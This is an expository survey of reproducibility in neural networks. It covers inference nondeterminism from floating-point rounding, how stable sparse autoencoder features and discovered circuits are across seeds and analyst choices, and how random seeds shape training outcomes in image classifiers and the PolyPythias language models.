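The same weights and input do not always produce exactly the same output. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first sum rounds away the 0.1, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

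Changing the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together, may change the order in which software adds the same numbers, which can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab explains that repeating the same batch on the same system normally gives identical results. But a public server batches requests that arrive around the same time, so one user's output can depend on how many other people are using the server.

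The company asked a large language model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most probable token. The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company fixed the order of addition so that it no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed the calculation, raising the running time from 26 to 42 seconds in a test on a smaller model.

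The same network can also give different outputs on different hardware. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations with a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary with 32-bit numbers. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the second. The two runs therefore produced different words, and each later token depended on the ones before it. These differences come from rounding, which can also make a training run hard to repeat exactly.

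Rounding matters less when a researcher measures a large effect on a single token, as in the indirect-object task, than when she compares long answers, but it could still obscure a head's small contribution. She should therefore run both arms on the same hardware, with the same software, number format and batch size. As a check, she can replace an activation with its own original value, which should leave the output unchanged.

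In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made part of this calculation identical across three generations of Nvidia processors by fixing the order of addition in the network's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens. They also found that one model's software inserts the current date into every prompt, so tests that ran past midnight no longer used the same input. This alone, apart from any rounding differences, made the outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts differ between processors.

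Researchers have the least control over hosted models, which run on a company's servers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that new processors, drivers and software libraries can change a model's arithmetic. A company can make these changes without notice, or replace the weights while keeping the model's name. A researcher who gets a different answer to the same prompt usually can't tell which of these happened, and can't go back to the old version to find out. Exact-copy experiments therefore require weights that the researcher can download and keep.

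## Do interpretability methods give the same answer twice on one network?

An interpretability method can give different results on the same network, depending on the analysis tool's random seed and on the settings and examples the researcher chooses. Because the network's weights stay fixed, the researcher can change only one of these and attribute any difference in the result to the analysis.

Before a researcher compares two networks, she needs to know how much the method's results differ between runs on the same network. Suppose she finds that 40% of the features in one network have a counterpart in another. If the method also matches only 40% of features when she runs it twice on one network, she has no evidence that the two networks differ.

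### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the dictionary method that others used to re-examine InceptionV1. An SAE takes a vector h, which holds the activations at one place in the network while it processes one token. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the calculation as

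z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are weights that the SAE learns. The first line, the encoder, turns h into a longer vector z. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent (one entry in the SAE's dictionary), and the function σ sets most of the entries to zero. The second line, the decoder, builds an approximation of h, called ĥ, from the entries that remain. Column i of W_dec is the direction e_i that latent i adds to the approximation when it is active. For example, if only latents 5 and 90 are active, with activations of 2 and 0.5, then ĥ = 2e₅ + 0.5e₉₀ + b_dec. A researcher can read the passages that activate latent 5 and give it a label such as "legal citations".

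Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z)

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second penalises the SAE for using too many latents, and α sets how heavily. In the standard design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and L_reg is the sum of the latents' activations (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE instead keeps only the k largest entries of z, so it needs no penalty.

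The tool seed sets the SAE's initial weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations from one network may learn different dictionaries if their tool seeds differ.

### Matching latents between runs

The order of a dictionary's entries is arbitrary, so researchers cannot match latents by number. They usually compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Many studies count a similarity of 0.7 or more as a match, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a match at this level is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Matched directions can still differ a good deal, since at a similarity of 0.7 one direction accounts for only 49% of the squared length of the other.

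Suppose SAE A and SAE B have three latents each, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The nearest-neighbour method pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B. It pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. All three similarities are above 0.7, so the researcher reports that 100% of A's latents recur in B.

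In one-to-one matching, each latent in B can be paired with only one latent in A. The researcher chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find without trying every combination. Here the best set is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.75 = 2.30. The similarity of A2–B2 is below 0.7, so the researcher reports that 67% of latents recur.

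On real SAEs, the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching seems to matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues used nearest neighbours, and when they repeated the matching one-to-one, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of Pythia 160M. The SAEs each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. The researchers matched the latents one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each matching. Only 42% of the latents met this test. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on a larger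 model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many of these "orphan" latents are interpretable. One represented abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. When a language model used an explanation of this latent to predict where it was active, the explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but the latent's best match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features that she would have found with another seed.

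Earlier studies had reported more agreement between runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the seed, although it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite this paper and one other as finding that separate runs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. In Paulo and Belrose's own comparison on GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty also agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

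A shared random seed may be another reason for the optimism about SAEs. Researchers had matched latents between SAEs trained on neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. These matches suggested that the SAEs had found features that persist from one layer to the next. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the good match probably depended on this, because two SAEs that start with the same random directions may keep some of them in the same places. Testing this would require retraining the SAEs with a different seed for each layer.

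Agreement also depends on the size of the dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, retrained TopK SAEs on a Google model that turns whole texts into vectors. Between two seeds, 470 of 512 latents matched (92%), as did 3,564 of 4,096 (87%) and 17,856 of 32,768 (54%). The largest SAE also used a higher k, which may explain part of the drop, since Paulo and Belrose found that a higher k lowers agreement. The larger dictionaries still contain many more latents that recur, so a researcher who wants a long list of reproducible features might do best to train several large SAEs and discard whatever appears in only one.

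Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used an SAE with only 15 latents to sort a reasoning model's sentences into a few kinds of step. They averaged the activations over each sentence, trained the SAE with five seeds and compared all ten pairs. On average, 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched, with a mean similarity of 0.886. An SAE this small can capture only the broadest differences between sentences, and these seem to be much the same across seeds.

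SAEs also agree more when they are trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations about as well as the reference did. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations, but two SAEs can do about equally well on this test with largely different latents.

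### What unstable latents contribute

Comparing two SAEs shows only whether a latent recurred once. To estimate how often each latent recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2. Every SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on the same activations in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. These reappearance rates averaged about 0.75.

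A latent counted as stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. The average of 0.75 is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the studies used different networks and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match.

According to explanations written by a language model, unstable latents tend to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "wr". Stable latents more often respond to the role of a word or phrase, such as negation in "no longer" and similar phrases. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly identified latents as stable or unstable 88% of the time.

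Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by deleting some latents from an SAE, replacing GPT-2's own activations with the SAE's approximation, and measuring how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make the comparison fair. Even then, deleting unstable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, and it made the SAE's approximation only slightly less accurate.

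This suggests that a researcher who wants to know what a network mostly does can ignore unstable latents without losing much. It is weaker evidence that any particular unstable latent is unimportant, because a latent that is active on one token in 550 could be very important for those tokens and still barely affect the average over all tokens. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would need to test the latent on the inputs that activate it.

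The design of the SAE also affects stability, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they compared types that use about 60 latents per token:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary trained for several values of k) | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
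| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the network's activations that the SAE reproduces. The designs that explain more variance are also less stable. Longer training reduces the instability, but about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues got both stability and accuracy by combining runs. They pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reproduced the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. During this training, some of its latents drifted towards directions that recur less often, presumably because these directions help reduce the error.

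### Is there one correct dictionary?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude about the network from this inconsistency. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs must converge on the same latents if four conditions hold: both minimise the same loss, each sees enough data to represent the same distribution of activations, training comes close to the lowest possible loss, and only one dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, achieves that lowest loss. The disagreement is mostly about whether the last two conditions hold.

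Paulo and Belrose doubt that SAEs uncover a network's true features. They note that the loss has many local optima, solutions that no small change in the weights can improve, and that training can stop at a different one for each seed. They also suspect that there are many useful ways to divide activations into categories, and that each category can be divided further. In their view, an SAE's latents are a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of what the network uses. Some researchers had hoped to list every feature of a model so they could check, for instance, that it will never lie. If Paulo and Belrose are right, failing to find a latent for lying in one SAE is poor evidence that the network has no such feature.

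Gerasimov and colleagues agree that individual latents can be arbitrary, but they find that the space these latents occupy is not. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has three latents that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Another SAE has three latents in the same space:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

Each set consists of three perpendicular directions and is a basis for the space, meaning that a weighted sum of its directions can produce any point. But the highest cosine similarity between a latent in the first set and one in the second is 2/3, which is below 0.7, so by the usual rule the two SAEs have no latents in common. An SAE would normally learn the basis that lets it use fewer latents at a time, but if both are equally good in this respect, the seed may determine which one it learns.

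Gerasimov and colleagues tested for this pattern in GPT-2. They took all the unstable latents of one SAE and found the few directions that best summarised them. These directions also summarised the unstable latents of other SAEs well, even though the individual latents rarely matched.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Crowding features into a small space is therefore enough to make latents unstable. The result also means that an unstable latent does not prove that the network lacks definite features there, because the 20 features in the plane were as real as the other 80 and the SAEs failed to separate them. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim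 that every unstable latent in a real network arises this way.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat consistency as an engineering goal. They want researchers to report it for every new kind of SAE, partly because nobody can reuse the labels for one dictionary if the next training run produces a different one. They propose a score,

PW-MCC = (1/n) max Σ |cos(a_i, b_j)|

where n is the number of latents in each dictionary, a_i and b_j are matched latents, and the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings. In the earlier example with three latents, the score is (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.75)/3 = 0.77.

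Song and colleagues reached a score of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on a language model, which they see as evidence that high consistency is attainable. The score is an average over pairs of latents, so it would be 0.80 if every pair had a similarity of 0.80, but also if two-thirds of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of only 0.40. Because it doesn't measure the percentage of latents that recurred, it doesn't directly contradict the lower percentages that Paulo and Belrose report.

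Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think that separate training runs can find the same dictionary. If no two different combinations of k latents in a dictionary give the same result, a known theorem implies that enough varied data, reconstructed without error, determines the dictionary apart from the order and scale of its entries. They tested TopK SAEs on artificial data made from 16 known features, three of them active at a time. The latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty.

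Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found the opposite on real language models, where TopK SAEs were the less consistent of the two. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues gave their TopK SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct k, which nobody knows for a real network. SAEs trained on real networks also fail to explain 10% or more of the variance, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

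Peng and colleagues are the most confident that a correct dictionary exists. They assume that a network's activations are sums of a few "atomic" features, which occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries for one input. They also show that an SAE too small to hold every atomic feature should find the most common ones first. This would explain why larger dictionaries agree less, since their extra latents represent rarer features that are harder to recover.

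If this is right, latents in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues found that 73% of the latents in a 4,096-latent SAE had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 latents. When they compared SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the latents matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the percentage that matched was usually close to zero.

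These results are hard to explain if dictionaries are arbitrary, but they mostly concern common features, and the other researchers also find that common latents tend to be more stable. The disagreement is about rare latents. Peng and colleagues would expect many of these to become stable in a larger SAE with a suitable k, but latents that are unstable because the network has no preferred basis would stay unstable at any SAE size. Peng and colleagues used models that produce one vector for a whole text, so this prediction still has to be tested on the internal activations of a language model.

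### Circuits found with different settings

Circuit discovery can also find different circuits in the same network. Wang and colleagues found their circuit in GPT-2 small largely by hand, but researchers have since automated the search. They treat the network as a graph, where an edge means that one component, such as an attention head, feeds its output into another. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, applies path patching to each edge in turn and removes the edge if the network's output hardly changes. Faster methods estimate the effect of every edge at once and keep the edges with the largest estimated effects.

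Redundancy makes the result partly arbitrary when an algorithm searches by removing routes one at a time. Suppose information can reach the output by two routes, and either is enough. If the algorithm starts with the first route, removing it doesn't change the output, so the algorithm discards it and then has to keep the second. If it started with the second, it would keep the first. GPT-2's backup heads show that trained networks do contain spare routes.

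Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every possible explanation of some very small networks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), they found that several different circuits could meet the field's usual criteria for a correct explanation, and so could several interpretations of what a circuit computes. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, which means that even perfect data cannot single out one answer. It can occur without redundant routes through the network, because one set of activations may also fit several accounts of the algorithm.

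In a second paper that year, Méloux and colleagues treated a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and asked how much it varies. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits found by one popular method. Larger samples can reduce this kind of variation, but they do not help if several circuits are equally correct.

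*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the answer depends on an analyst's choices. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk systems reach decisions, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would document the same thing. He again used GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. He combined published options for seven choices, such as how to score the edges, what to replace a signal with, how to measure success and which prompts to use. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

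The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) described a small circuit in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than 4% of their combined edges. For two circuits of the median size, 200 edges, 4% is about 15 shared edges, compared with about one expected by chance.

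The 73.2% figure probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. Mahale compared circuits with as few as 10 edges to circuits with 10,000, and more than half of the successful combinations used the same measure of success because the other measures often produced no circuit. When he compared only circuits of equal size, and only by layer, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the discovered circuits carry some information about where the computation happens, but less than a reader of a single published circuit might assume.

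In this experiment, the seed determined which prompts the method used, and fixing it lowered the disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Fixing the measure of success lowered it from 73.2% to 59.4%. An analyst who gets similar circuits from several seeds has therefore not tested the choices that matter most.

### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They used a simple copying task in which the prompt contains the tokens A B C D and later A B C again, and the model should continue with D. They sorted tokens into four groups by how common they are in the training data. In each model, they ran ACDC three times on each group and three times on a mixed sample, which gave 75 circuits in total.

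The circuits for copying common and rare tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger, but they all seem to carry out one computation. When Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other groups of tokens, the edges that seemed specific to one group were also useful for the others. In every model but the smallest, the edges that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Activations from one group also worked when the researchers inserted them into a run on another.

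The tests might have missed a real difference, so Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components. On these networks, the same procedure correctly found that both the circuits and their computations differed.

How researchers test a circuit affects whether they notice such differences. Many keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the algorithm removed. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit that looks complete under the looser test may therefore depend on parts of the network that the researcher thinks she has excluded.

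Mahale considered whether his circuits were interchangeable too, but found that their behavior agreed barely more than chance would produce. Both results can be correct. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale changed the method, and his smallest circuits may have been too small to do the task on their own. Each study also covers only one or two simple tasks. Two circuits with different edges could be two mechanisms or two descriptions of one, and a researcher has to run each circuit on the other's inputs to tell which.

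### Certified circuits

Anani and colleagues try to remove some of this variation by keeping only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the examples. Their procedure works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability p.
2. Run the algorithm on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this many times, and record how often each component or edge appears in the circuit.
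4. Include it if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than a share τ, and otherwise make no decision.

They prove that, with high confidence, none of the definite decisions would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, for instance, log 0.6 / log 0.9 is about 4.8, so the guarantee covers any four changes. Each run then uses only about a tenth of the examples. With p = 0.5, the formula gives zero, so the guarantee requires the researcher to delete most of her data in each run.

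The resulting circuits were also smaller and often more accurate. In image classifiers, their accuracy was up to 56% higher on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. In GPT-2 small, they had up to 80% fewer edges and were at least as accurate. Anani and colleagues think ordinary circuits include parts that respond to accidental properties of the examples, such as a bird that appears in some of the crocodile pictures.

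The guarantee covers only a few changes to the examples. Paraphrasing every prompt, which made a large difference in the work of Méloux and colleagues, would usually involve far more than four changes. The guarantee also holds only if the analyst keeps the same algorithm, measure of success and way of replacing signals. In Mahale's experiment, each of these choices affected the conclusion more than the choice of prompts did, so an analyst who uses certified circuits would still need to repeat the whole procedure with other reasonable settings.

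## What changes when a network is retrained with a different random seed?

Retraining a network with a new seed usually produces about the same accuracy but different weights, a different order of neurons and different answers to many individual inputs.

### What a seed controls

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the random parts of training. These are the initial weights, the order of the examples (and so which of them share a batch), dropout and, for image classifiers, data augmentation, which often means cropping or flipping each picture at random. Each of these can have its own seed, so the single s in the earlier formula becomes a list:

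W = Train(A, D, H, s_init, s_order, s_aug, s_drop, ε)

The last term, ε, stands for hardware nondeterminism, the rounding differences described earlier, which no seed controls. Summers and Dinneen tested cuDNN, Nvidia's library of basic neural network operations, and found that the output of a single operation varied by 0.003% in one case. Researchers can only switch this variation off, which makes the operations about 15% slower.

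To measure one source of randomness, Summers and Dinneen varied its seed and held everything else constant. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, 100 times for each source:

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
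| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN nondeterminism | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The networks were about 90% accurate, so two of them could disagree on 10.7% of the images only if they shared fewer than half of their mistakes. If each source of variation contributed independently, the four together would give a standard deviation of about 0.47, but the measured value was 0.26. Any one source seems to be enough to produce nearly all the variation.

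### How small a change is enough

Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in a network's first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and compared training runs with and without the change. Everything else about the two runs was identical. After one pass through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points, and after three passes by more than 10 points (41.27% and 30.85%). Both finished at about 90%. When Summers and Dinneen repeated this 100 times with different weights, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points and pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the images. Both figures were nearly the same as when they replaced all the initial weights.

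Training amplifies tiny differences, so anything that changes the weights causes at least as much variation as changing one bit. This explains why all the sources cause similar amounts of variation. The effect needs a hidden layer. In a purely linear model, changing one bit never altered a test prediction. The effect also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, where the networks were over 99% accurate, a one-bit change caused only about half as much disagreement as varying all the sources together.

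Code and a seed are not enough to reproduce a trained network. If a researcher loses the weights and retrains with the same seed but leaves cuDNN's nondeterminism on, the new network will probably differ from the original as much as one trained with a different seed would.

### Does it matter which random choice changes?

Summers and Dinneen found that the initial weights and the order of the data contribute about equally to the variation between networks, and other studies agree. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that the two affected accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input to a similar degree, but had no effect on accuracy on inputs like those in training.

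Varying one source of randomness at a time can't show whether two sources interact. To test that, a researcher has to pair each set of initial weights with each data order. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined the initial weights of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine, which gave 90 new training runs, and measured how well each network generalised after fine-tuning. A seed's original score predicted neither how its initial weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) nor how its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The paper concludes that the combination matters, since initial weights that were simply lucky should have done well with any data order. But it trained each combination only once, and a one-bit change can alter the outcome, so part of the apparent interaction may be chance.

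In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that shared initial weights can still have a detectable effect on trained language models. They trained one model, the teacher, to favour a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. A student counted as affected if it was more likely to name the animal than every one of the control students, which were trained on numbers from an ordinary model. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students were affected, compared with 47% when they shared only their initial weights, 16% when they shared only the order of their data, and 19% when they shared neither.

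In a second family of models, however, sharing the training text had at least as large an effect as sharing the initial weights (48% versus 37%). The percentages also depend on which training settings Tang and colleagues tried. Their results still show that two networks can be related in a way that accuracy and disagreement rates might not reveal.

### Branching two runs from one checkpoint

If small differences matter so much, it would help to know when in training they matter. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this by branching:

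1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies.
2. Finish training both copies, with a different data order and different augmentation for each.
3. Blend their weights in various proportions, and measure the error of each blend.

They call the greatest rise in error the barrier:

barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

Here W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of final weights, E is the error, and α runs from 0 to 1, with α = ½ giving the plain average. If the barrier is close to zero, both copies lie in one connected region of low error, and a researcher can average their weights with little or no increase in error. A large barrier means the copies have reached separate solutions. Frankle and colleagues treated anything below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

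When copies of a network branched before any training, blends of their weights did no better than random guessing for all but the smallest network, even though the copies had started from the same weights. If the copies branched later, blending no longer raised the error. Branching after 1.5% and 3% of training was late enough for two networks on CIFAR-10, while two larger networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, needed 16% and 20%. Copies that branch later also have less time to separate, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a full-length training run after each branch and got the same results.

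In this design, the two copies receive different data until training ends. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, instead changed one copy once and then trained both with the same data order, augmentation and arithmetic. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only a very large change, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, created one. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, as were networks that took smaller steps for longer at the start of training, but combining the two did not remove the early sensitivity.

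Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through CIFAR-10 and only then let them differ, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. In Frankle and colleagues' study, copies of a similar network that split at that point would have had no barrier between them. Both results can be right, because two networks can lie in one region of low error and still classify many individual photographs differently. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks with no barrier between them differed in their internal activations.

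Two networks that branch from the same training run late can be averaged, so each neuron in one probably still corresponds to the neuron with the same number in the other. This makes the networks easy to compare. But if both have a certain feature, they may have learned it during the training they shared, so a researcher who wants independent evidence should train each network from the beginning.

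### Fifty language models

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers. For language models, the largest public set of repeated training runs is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It extends Pythia, a family of language models whose weights and training data are public. *PolyPythias* adds nine new training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the originals, that makes ten seeds per size and 50 runs in total. Each run has 143,000 steps and 154 saved checkpoints.

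In these runs, the seed changes both the initial weights and the data. The software shuffles the documents before joining them and cutting them into sequences of equal length, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. If two of the main runs differ, a researcher cannot tell whether the initial weights or the data caused the difference. Tang and colleagues used some additional runs of the 160-million-weight model that keep the initial weights and change only the data order.

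Van der Wal and colleagues compared the networks' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of questions on which two networks agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. With four equally popular options, p_e is 0.25, so networks that agree on 62.5% of the questions have a kappa of (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5.

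Agreement between each seed and the original run, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak came from all the networks giving the same uninformed answer, rather than from shared knowledge.

Accuracy varied little between networks of the same size trained with different seeds, and the networks learned grammatical information, such as parts of speech, at similar points in training. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore describe language model training as largely stable. This is fair for averages, but a kappa of 0.5 means that networks with similar scores still answer many questions differently, so a finding about how one network answers a particular question may not hold for another.

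Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size, were clear outliers. Both had sudden spikes in training error and finished with unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and spread, then used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs went through the states in order, whereas the two outliers returned to earlier ones. They began to depart from the normal sequence long before their accuracy fell. However, reliable predictions of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so this is not yet a useful early warning. Someone who had trained only seed 3 might have mistaken its unusual behaviour for a property of the model.

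### When predictions converge and diverge

Kappa considers only which answer a network chooses. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared all the probabilities that the PolyPythias networks give to possible next tokens. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that two networks give to token t. It is zero if the networks make identical predictions, and it grows as they differ. Averaged over many contexts and pairs of seeds, it went through four phases:

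| Phase | Training steps | What the networks predict | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Every token is about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Common tokens are more likely, whatever the context | Falls quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Predictions begin to depend on context | Rises quickly |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Use of context improves | Falls slowly in larger networks |

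In the third phase, surprisingly, every network keeps getting better at prediction while the networks grow less alike. To see how this can happen, suppose the next word is A or B with equal probability, and two networks start by assigning a probability of 0.25 to each of four words, including A and B. Their predictions are identical, and each has an average error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word) of 1.39. Later, one network gives A 0.6 and B 0.2, the other does the reverse, and both give the remaining two words 0.1 each. Each network's error has fallen to 1.06, but the KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.44.

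The fourth phase starts around the time induction heads form. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the network repeat what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

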